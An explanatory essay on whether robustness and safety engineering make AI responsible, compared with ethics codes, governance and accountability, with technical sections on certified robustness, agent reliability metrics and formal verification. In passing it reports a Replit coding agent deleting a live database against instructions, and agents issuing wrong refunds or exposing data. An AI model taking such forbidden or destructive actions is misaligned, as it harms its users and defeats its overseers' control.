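# Whether technical robustness and safety make AI responsible, compared with ethics codes, governance and accountability

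## What "responsible AI" means and what is claimed for engineering

Responsible AI is an umbrella term for efforts to build and use artificial intelligence safely, ethically and for social benefit. Companies use it for their internal reviews and product tests, governments for their AI policies, and academics for a field of study that runs from computer science to law and philosophy. These groups share little beyond that general aim. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study for a British research programme, Tollon and Vallor (2025) found no settled consensus on what the term means or ought to mean. They date the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it for research into making their products fairer, safer, more private and more transparent.

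The label "responsible AI" arrived between about 2016 and 2019, when companies, governments and professional bodies were issuing statements of the values that AI should respect. By 2022 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum put the number of AI guidelines, policy recommendations and strategy reports at over 600. Incentives changed when commercial products built on large language models arrived. Tollon and Vallor record that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter/X disbanded responsible AI teams. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed unfair bias from its remit. Much of the effort now goes into what the industry calls frontier safety, which means testing the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and building controls around them.

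That shift favours the view that AI is responsible if it works. On this view, a responsible system does what its designers meant it to do, keeps doing so when conditions change, and does not hurt anyone, so responsibility is something engineers achieve. Others think responsibility lies in ethical principles, in law and oversight, or in people who must answer when harm occurs. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because "responsible" has several meanings and the rival camps often rely on different ones.

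### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose Mara walks a neighbour's dog for money. She unclips the lead beside a cycle path, the dog runs after a squirrel, and a cyclist swerves, falls and breaks a wrist. Who is responsible?

In one sense the dog is responsible, because it was a cause of the fall. Mara and the squirrel were causes too. For this causal sense, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a test from legal theory: something is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce that outcome. The test does not rank causes by importance. Anything can pass it, including a storm or a piece of software, and passing it does not imply blame.

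Mara also had a responsibility before anything went wrong, because taking the job gave her a duty to keep the dog from hurting people. Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility and divide it into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. To be assigned fairly, they say, a duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable in practice, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. A client who expected Mara to control nine dogs at once would be giving her a duty she could not achieve in practice. The dog may have a task, such as fetching a ball, but it has no moral or legal duties.

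The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008) that the most basic kind of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself, which a rational being can do by offering a justification or an excuse. Suppose Mara lets a dog off its lead, a cyclist falls as a result, and the cyclist asks Mara why she did it. Mara could justify her action by saying that she needed both hands to pull a child off the path. Or she could offer an excuse, admitting that unclipping the lead was wrong but giving good reasons for the fright or confusion in which she did it. Even if her answer is weak, she is responsible in this sense because she can give an account of her reasons, which the dog cannot do.

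Porter and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask a person for reasons when she was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

Legal liability has its own conditions. In negligence, the cyclist must show that Mara owed her a duty of care, that Mara breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. If any of these is missing, the claim fails, even if Mara feels guilty. Conversely, under strict liability, which requires no fault, the dog's owner might have to pay although he was at his desk all afternoon and had chosen his dog walker carefully.

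Finally, "responsible" can describe a person's character. Mara may be someone who checks the clip on the lead, finds out which dogs chase squirrels, and gives an injured stranger her phone number. A clean record is some evidence of this virtue, but it is weaker than it looks, because even conscientious people can cause accidents and careless people can go years without causing any.

Most such lists descend from one by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts the story of a drunken sea captain that he used to illustrate them. The fivefold list also matches one that British researchers in computer science, robotics, law, philosophy and the social sciences drew up after a meeting in July 2023. RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* (2023) introduces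 that list. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military uses of AI that discusses the declaration in a later version, gives its types as causal, moral, legal, role and virtue responsibility. The declaration's signatories add that responsibility is a relation. One is responsible *to* somebody, so looking at an agent or a system in isolation misses half of it.

A delivery robot in the dog's place can cause the fall, and it has a task. According to Porter and colleagues, nothing else on the list applies to it. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can neither owe legal duties nor be liable. Porter and colleagues also deny that it has moral duties, because it cannot choose not to act as it does and so is not a voluntary actor. They present this more as a working assumption than as something they have proved, and other philosophers reach the same conclusion for other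 reasons, such as AI's lack of consciousness or understanding. Someone who expects future systems to become moral agents could reject it for those systems, but it is hard to dispute for the robot on the cycle path. Making that robot more dependable would not make it able to owe anyone an explanation.

### Why the phrase points at people

If machines cannot be responsible in most of these senses, the usual defence of the phrase "responsible AI" is that it does not describe the machine. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) treats AI as a socio-technical ecosystem, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions that build it, choose its data, deploy it and live with the results. In Dignum's account, the social part of this ecosystem needs to be ethical or responsible, not the artefact. Responsible AI therefore demands that people and organisations take more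 responsibility than before, both for what their systems do and for deciding to use AI for the purpose at all. Dignum says it is "more than designing systems whose result can be trusted", and includes how people design the systems, why, and who takes part.

Tollon and Vallor distinguish four uses of "responsible AI": a research agenda, an ambition for governance, a community of people with a stake in AI, and a desired type of product. The last use, which covers much work on technical standards and assurance, applies "responsible" to the technology rather than to its developer or user. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to the system, but gives it a meaning similar to Dignum's. It defines a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use, according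 to specifications and the rules of its field. Although this definition describes a system, the paper places robustness, a classic engineering virtue, under a related term, "trustworthy AI".

Some philosophers and lawyers think the phrase "responsible AI" does harm whatever its users intend. Zhou (2025), in *Deconstructing 'Responsible AI'*, criticises it for misleadingly humanising machines and proposes to read it as "responsible in name only". The objection is roughly that responsibility is a quality of agents, and calling AI "responsible" invites people to credit software with a moral quality, especially since most of them know an AI policy only by its label. When the software fails, they may then resent it and overlook the company behind it, and a company that expects this has less reason to take care. The same objection applies to "trustworthy AI". Porter and colleagues describe how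 people or firms similarly play down their own moral duties by speaking of transferring them to a machine. As an easy remedy, critics propose calling the machine reliable or safe, and speaking of people being responsible *about* AI.

A fair reply to the critics is that people have long called swords trusty without expecting goodwill from them, and that policies under the disputed labels mostly place their demands on developers and users. Whether the label shifts blame in practice is an empirical question, and the critics' case rests on a plausible guess about how the public reads it. That guess is more plausible for AI than for older tools because AI can answer in fluent English.

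Under this objection, the demands one can properly make of the machine itself are largely engineering demands, such as reliability and safety. Meeting them would not make the machine responsible, because the word "responsible" applies to the people involved.

### Four approaches

Engineering starts from a specification of what the system should and should not do, and a description of the conditions in which it will work. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain; for a delivery robot, they might include dry pavements, daylight and a top speed. The team then designs the system, tests it, looks for ways it could lead to harm, and monitors it in use. This produces both a system and evidence about its behaviour. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, takes its definitions from international standards. Reliability is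 the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, which for NIST includes limiting harm to people when the system is used in a setting nobody planned for. For example, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues say that a system should warn the user or decline to predict when it receives inputs unlike its training data.

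In an ethics code, a company, profession or government sets out values as principles, usually without legal force, and expects developers to apply them. Dignum reports that guidelines from around the world converge on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but that their interpretation in practice varies widely. To apply such principles to a product, a team using the Design for Values method identifies the values at stake, decides how to settle moral questions (by an algorithm, by the user's choice or by regulation), and links each value to formal requirements. For the robot, "privacy" might become a norm against keeping pictures of passers-by, and then a requirement to delete camera footage within an hour. Critics doubt that codes change conduct much without enforcement.

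Governance involves reviewing a proposal and its documents, then approving it, refusing it or setting conditions. Companies do this through review boards, risk assessments and someone with the authority to stop a launch. External governance comes from regulators, standards bodies and statutes such as the EU AI Act, which scales a provider's duties to the risk of the system. For the robot, a city council might license twenty machines on two streets and require a report of every collision.

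Accountability after harm begins when something goes wrong or someone alleges that it has. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences. A court hearing the cyclist's claim is such a forum, as is a parliamentary committee. The process establishes who caused the harm, who had a duty and who fell short of it, and it ends in compensation, punishment, exoneration or a changed practice. With AI, there may be a responsibility gap, where nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible because the people involved lacked control over the system or could not foresee what it would do.

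The four approaches overlap. A regulator may demand test results, an ethics code may commit a firm to testing, and firms fund a good deal of safety work because they fear lawsuits. But the approaches produce different things, so praise for one does not prove the case against the others.

### Four claims for engineering

The claim "Responsible AI is robust and safe AI" can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence. In the table, "robust and safe" describes a system in a stated use, and "responsible" describes how people build and use it.

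| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Being robust and safe is what being responsible consists in. | A conceivable case in which one is present without the other |
| Sufficiency | If a system is robust and safe, its makers and users have done all that responsibility asks. | One robust and safe system that people build or use irresponsibly |
| Necessity | Nobody builds or uses a system responsibly unless it is robust and safe. | One responsible use of a system that is not robust or not safe |
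| Priority | Robustness and safety should come before ethical, legal and accountability work, in time or in weight. | A decision of another kind that has to come first, or a conflict in which another aim should win |

The identity claim is the strongest of these. It entails both sufficiency and necessity, so a counterexample to either refutes it. Sufficiency and necessity together do not entail identity, because two different properties could always occur together. Taken literally, the identity claim already fits poorly with the five senses of "responsible", since robustness is a property of a system under certain conditions, whereas owing a duty or answering a question is something people do. A defender could instead propose using "responsible" to mean "robust and safe" when it comes before "AI". Facts cannot refute a proposal about usage, but one can ask what it leaves out and whether people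 who hear the word would feel misled.

The claim that safety has priority is separate from the other claims. A house needs both foundations and a roof, but the foundations come first. Someone can therefore accept that safety is necessary but deny that it has priority, or think it should be funded first while accepting that some responsible projects do without it.

Whether technical robustness is necessary for responsible AI depends on how much robustness is required and when. A hospital team that tests an unreliable diagnostic model on old records, with no patient affected, seems to act responsibly. The claim that robustness is necessary is more plausible for systems in real use where failures can hurt people, which is presumably what its defenders mean.

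Whether technical robustness and safety are enough to make AI responsible also depends on how broadly "safe" is defined. NIST's definition, again from an international standard, covers danger to human life, health, property or the environment. A hiring program that rejects qualified women does not directly endanger any of these. A broader definition that covered every loss society finds unacceptable would include unfair rejection, and would make it much easier to defend the claim that safety is enough. But someone would then have to decide which losses are unacceptable, and they cannot do that by testing alone.

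Few writers explicitly defend the identity claim. It appears more often in programmes that treat responsibility as a feature of the product. Tollon and Vallor warn that corporations may adopt an artificially narrow definition of responsible AI that suits their interests, and that such definitions often serve to reassure the public that experts have solved the problems or soon will. That reassurance comes close to the sufficiency claim, but Tollon and Vallor are describing a view they criticise, and a company's engineers might state their own view more modestly. Dignum rejects both the identity and sufficiency claims. The necessity claim has the most reputable support, because NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics.

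In one passage, NIST calls for the most urgent attention to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. This also comes close to putting engineering first, but it ranks risks rather than ways of addressing them. The right response to a lethal risk may be an engineering fix, such as a better braking system, or a governance measure, such as a ban.

### How official frameworks combine the approaches

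Neither of the two best-known official frameworks favors one of the four approaches over the others. Both use the term "trustworthy AI" rather than "responsible AI". Drawing conclusions about responsible AI from them requires the further premise that putting an untrustworthy system into use is irresponsible, which most people would accept.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the group's draft, which the Commission published in December 2018, trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The group argued for including robustness because "even with good intentions, a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". This is a sound argument that robustness is necessary, but it doesn't show that robustness is sufficient. After receiving more than 500 comments, the group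 presented a final version in April 2019 with three components: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Respect for the law, which had been part of ethical purpose in the draft, became a separate component. The group considered each component necessary but none sufficient, so by its account good engineering is required for trustworthy AI but is not enough on its own.

The group set seven requirements under the three components. Two are "technical robustness and safety" and "accountability". The other five are that people keep control over the system, that it protect privacy and use well-managed data, that its workings be open to inspection, that it treat people fairly, and that it benefit society and the environment.

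Technical robustness and safety covers resilience, security, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results and a fallback plan. Accountability covers auditability, mechanisms for assigning responsibility, and accessible redress for people harmed by a system. It makes sense to separate the two because a fallback plan may stop the delivery robot before it reaches the cyclist, but it won't compensate her for her wrist injury if the robot fails to stop. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

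NIST's framework, which the agency is now revising, also has seven items. A trustworthy system does its intended job dependably ("valid and reliable"), is safe, withstands attacks and shocks, protects privacy, keeps harmful bias in check, gives results that people can explain and understand, and is "accountable and transparent". Robustness falls under the first item. NIST's diagram shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside all the others because it relates to each of them and to what goes on inside the organisations around the system. NIST does not treat security or accuracy as sufficient, and it calls both highly secure but unfair systems and accurate systems that nobody can interpret undesirable.

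NIST says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which suggests that a system needs all seven on its list, but it also says that all seven rarely apply in every setting. It warns that the characteristics can conflict with each other. Protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Analysis can reveal and measure such trade-offs, but according to NIST, how to resolve them depends on the values involved in the context, and people have to choose both the metrics and the thresholds that count as good enough. An engineer can report that the delivery robot fails to see one cyclist in a hundred thousand, but somebody else may have to decide whether that is safe enough for a street beside a school, and defend that decision.

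## How robustness and reliability are measured

To measure how dependable an AI system is, evaluators must decide what counts as an error, which situations to test, and how to combine the results. The simplest measure is average error, the share of answers the system gets wrong on examples it has not seen before. If a delivery robot's camera software misclassifies 200 of 10,000 new street photographs, its average error is 2%.

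That figure predicts the robot's performance well if the streets it meets resemble the photographs. It does not show how the errors are distributed. The 200 mistakes could be scattered randomly among lamp posts and litter bins, or they could all be cyclists at dusk, and the average would still be 2%. The figure also gives little information about pictures that differ even slightly from the sample. An image classifier with an excellent average may still change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

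### Worst-case error

Worst-case error is a stricter measure. For each photograph, the engineer defines a set of allowed changes and counts the system as wrong if any change in the set would make it wrong. Usually the set contains every change below some fixed size, ε. A developer who trains a model to be robust in this sense looks for the settings θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

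In the formula, x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the pixels. The model f, whose behaviour depends on the settings θ, classifies the altered photograph, and L is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the largest penalty that any allowed change can cause. E averages this penalty over all photographs, and the outer minimum selects the θ that makes the average as small as possible. If ε is zero, no changes are allowed and the formula reduces to ordinary training on average error.

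Worst-case error is never lower than average error on the same photographs, and it can be much higher. Suppose the robot's software gets 200 of 10,000 photographs wrong as they stand, and a small alteration could make it get another 3,000 wrong. Its average error is 2%, but its worst-case error, which counts both groups, is 32%.

Nobody can try every allowed change to a photograph containing 150,000 numbers, so engineers search for damaging changes instead. The search can miss some, so the worst-case error they report may be too low. Defences that look strong in fixed tests also often fail against attackers who adapt to them. For these reasons, researchers began to look for guarantees.

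### Certified radius

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every change within a stated set. Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get one for a large image classifier. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work builds on.

The method adds random noise to every pixel of a photograph, asks the model to classify the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two photographs that differ only slightly produce almost the same spread of noisy copies, so the most common answer cannot flip abruptly between them. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer is then constant within a radius of

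R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 99% of noisy copies as "cyclist" and the other 1% as "hedge". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the difference is about 4.65. Multiplying by σ/2, which is 0.25, gives a certified radius of about 1.16.

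The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. With colour values running from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 is small. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows each value to change by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. The model may well handle a white pixel or rain on the lens correctly, but this certificate does not cover either.

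More noise gives a larger radius if pA stays the same. But noise also hides what is in the picture, which tends to lower pA, so developers have to balance the two. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities exactly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and calculates a cautious lower estimate of pA. If the estimate is 0.5 or less, the system abstains. Otherwise it issues a certificate, with a 0.1% chance that the certificate is false. Sampling also limits the radius, R. In theory R grows without bound as pA approaches 1, but even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower estimate of pA is only about 0.99993. This limits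 R to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for any change to the input within a certified radius, even if that answer is wrong. If the robot's software misclassifies a cyclist as a hedge with a certified radius of 1.16, it will make the same mistake on every input within that radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model is both correct and certified at a given radius.

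Smoothing is now seven years old, and its main drawbacks are well known. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image. It offers a deterministic alternative that limits by design how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input, and extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still judges that smoothing has so far scaled better than exact verification and given better certified accuracy. It tries to reduce the computation needed for certificates by relaxing the guarantee to hold on average over inputs rather than for each one.

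The AI systems most people now use are harder to certify than image classifiers. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both text and images, certification suits individual perception components, such as the image encoder. It remains difficult to certify a whole model, including how it combines text with images, follows instructions and writes its answer. Most evidence of a chatbot's or AI agent's dependability therefore comes from repeated testing.

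### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or changing records. A task can take dozens of steps, and an agent may take different steps each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single accuracy score leaves out most of what a user needs to know about an agent. One of its examples is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

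One study surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control treat reliability, and found four recurring dimensions. Consistency is whether an AI agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results. This is a narrow definition of safety, and the study does not cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent has the right goals.

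The four dimensions contain twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far each task's success rate over repeated runs is from 50% |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the types of action and their frequency |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
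| Consistency | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
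| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success had higher stated confidence than a failure, over all such pairs |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no violation of the rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks that do involve a violation |

The outcome metric shows how reliability can differ from accuracy. For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent passes the same half of its tasks on every run and fails the rest. Its p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so its score is 1. Another agent passes every task half the time, so its p is always 0.5 and its score is 0. Both agents have an accuracy of 50%, but the first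 is much easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

The formula scores erratic agents somewhat too high when there are few runs. The study ran each task five times, and an agent cannot succeed in exactly half of five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The robustness scores are ratios, so an agent does not score well merely because it is capable. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail scores 0.9 (72/80), while an agent that is 20% accurate with or without the faults scores 1.

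Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. The Brier score combines the two qualities, and here it comes to 0.84. The score also depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. If the agent succeeded on 95% of its tasks and always reported 95% confidence, its calibration and discrimination would be unchanged, but its score would rise to about 0.95.

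Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A company might find the second agent merely annoying but the first impossible to deploy, for instance if the first leaked customers' personal data.

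The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used for predictability. The study leaves safety out of this average because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score is also an average and can hide one too, as the two agents with scores of 0.99 show. Safety engineers deal with this by using hazard analysis and setting target failure rates for the worst outcomes.

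### How far reliability trailed accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

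The researchers ran each task five times, reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the format of data and tool interfaces. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was. They also used a language model to judge violations and their severity.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, even among the latest models. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although they cannot exclude other explanations. Since a rise in accuracy can lift the Brier score by itself, the overall score probably overstates progress in reliability.

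Consistency was the main weakness. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computation varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models being able to solve a problem in more ways, which makes them vary more from run to run.

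Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instruction. The latest models handled rewording modestly better.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So an agent's confidence may match its overall success rate without helping a user spot a particular mistake.

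Recent models also broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations, such as exposing data without authorisation, occurred, but rarely.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The researchers used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another scaffold might have given different results. The language model that judged safety may have made mistakes. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

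A broader objection is that reliability will improve without separate attention as models become more capable. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can have very different patterns of failure. Their reply is convincing for the models they tested, but it doesn't establish how quickly these differences will shrink as models improve. A related dispute is whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability.

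More reliability is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. The reliability a system needs also depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its output, but the researchers think it would be unacceptable on its own.

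### Easy questions, every time

A newer test suggests that stronger models released since that study are still inconsistent, even on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

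The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. A model's single-try score is the share of questions it answers correctly on one attempt. Under the strictest score, the model gets credit for a family only if it answers all the variants correctly on repeated tries. Under the most lenient score, it gets credit if it succeeds at least once in several tries.

| Measure | Five best models |
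|---|---|
| At least one success per family | 100% |
| Single try | 96% to 98% |
| Consistent success across a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the highest consistency score. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and strictest scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Nearly all the larger models succeeded at least once on almost every family of questions, so the models clearly had the ability to answer, but they did not succeed every time.

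Some gap is inevitable, because small error rates add up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 16 questions in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this when they had to get four variants right on four tries each, which suggests that their errors cluster on certain questions. This helps developers, who can look for what those questions have in common. One common factor is vision, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

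These percentages do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions where a failure would look absurd. The exam is better evidence of the gap between occasional and consistent success than of how common such failures are in daily use.

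Humanity's First Exam also defines reliability differently from Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents. The exam gives credit only for consistent success, while the study gives full marks for consistency to an agent that fails a task every time, because its failures are predictable. A buyer who compares the two "reliability" scores without noticing this difference could trust the wrong system.

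### Formal proof

Formal verification can cover every input of a given kind, including inputs that no one has tested. Engineers write a specification as a mathematical statement about a program, and a person or an AI system constructs a proof that the program satisfies it. A small, trusted program called a kernel checks each step, so a proof it accepts can be relied on even if the proof's author is unreliable.

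Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work and were too expensive for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can test only a sample of the possible inputs, since there are about a trillion that are just five bytes long.

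The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification required a test program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote proofs for 239 such programs, and the kernel of the proof system Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files, where certain inputs could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for it.

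These results are much stronger than any amount of fuzzing could give, but they hold only relative to the specification and a model of the computer. In that model, each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and the Linux operating system is described mathematically. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points into each library, so the rest of the library could still contain bugs. Some of the proofs apply to the code only after Claude repaired it.

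A program can also satisfy a no-crash specification and be useless. A library for unpacking compressed files would pass if it always returned an empty file and exited normally. Ruling that out takes a specification that also describes the correct output. In one example from the same project, according to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format.

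*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a kernel checked against specifications that people had approved. Readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. If one of those lines is wrong, the proof can be flawless without showing that the software has the intended properties. But a sceptic knows which lines to examine, and checking 26,000 is far easier than checking 6.5 million.

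Although AI wrote these proofs, they concern conventional software and do not establish that an AI system will behave well. Engineers could prove that the delivery robot's braking program sends a stop signal within a tenth of a second of receiving the label "person". Proving that the camera software applies this label to every person would require a mathematical definition of what a person looks like in pixels, which nobody has. Certificates such as the one from randomised smoothing avoid this problem because they prove only that the label does not change when the pixels change a little.

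### What a result establishes

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Changing the definition of failure can change the result. They count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it from invented premises, but count passing a question to a person as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for an answer. Grading only the final answers would reverse both results. The choice of definition may also favour some people's interests over others'.

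A proper claim about the robot might be that on dry pavements, in daylight and at no more than walking pace, this version of the software fails to stop for a person less than once in 100,000 encounters. To support that with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a failure. The claim would not cover rain, a crowd outside a stadium, or someone trying to confuse the camera.

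Such evidence also becomes outdated. Pan and colleagues say that when anyone changes a model, prompt, tool or workflow, engineers must retest the affected parts, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. This is demanding because developers may update AI products every few weeks. If a team replaced the robot's camera software after its 300,000 encounters, it would have good evidence only about the earlier version of the robot.

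Within these limits, reliability results are unusually solid for this field because other people can repeat the test or recheck the proof, and can show that a claim is false. The results establish that a system shows a stated behaviour under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They regard reliability as necessary for deployment but not sufficient, and worry that companies will use good scores to justify releasing agents too soon.

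## How safety engineering treats a whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work shaped the field of system safety, distinguishes reliability from safety more sharply than the researchers who measured AI agents do. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, the first of which is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

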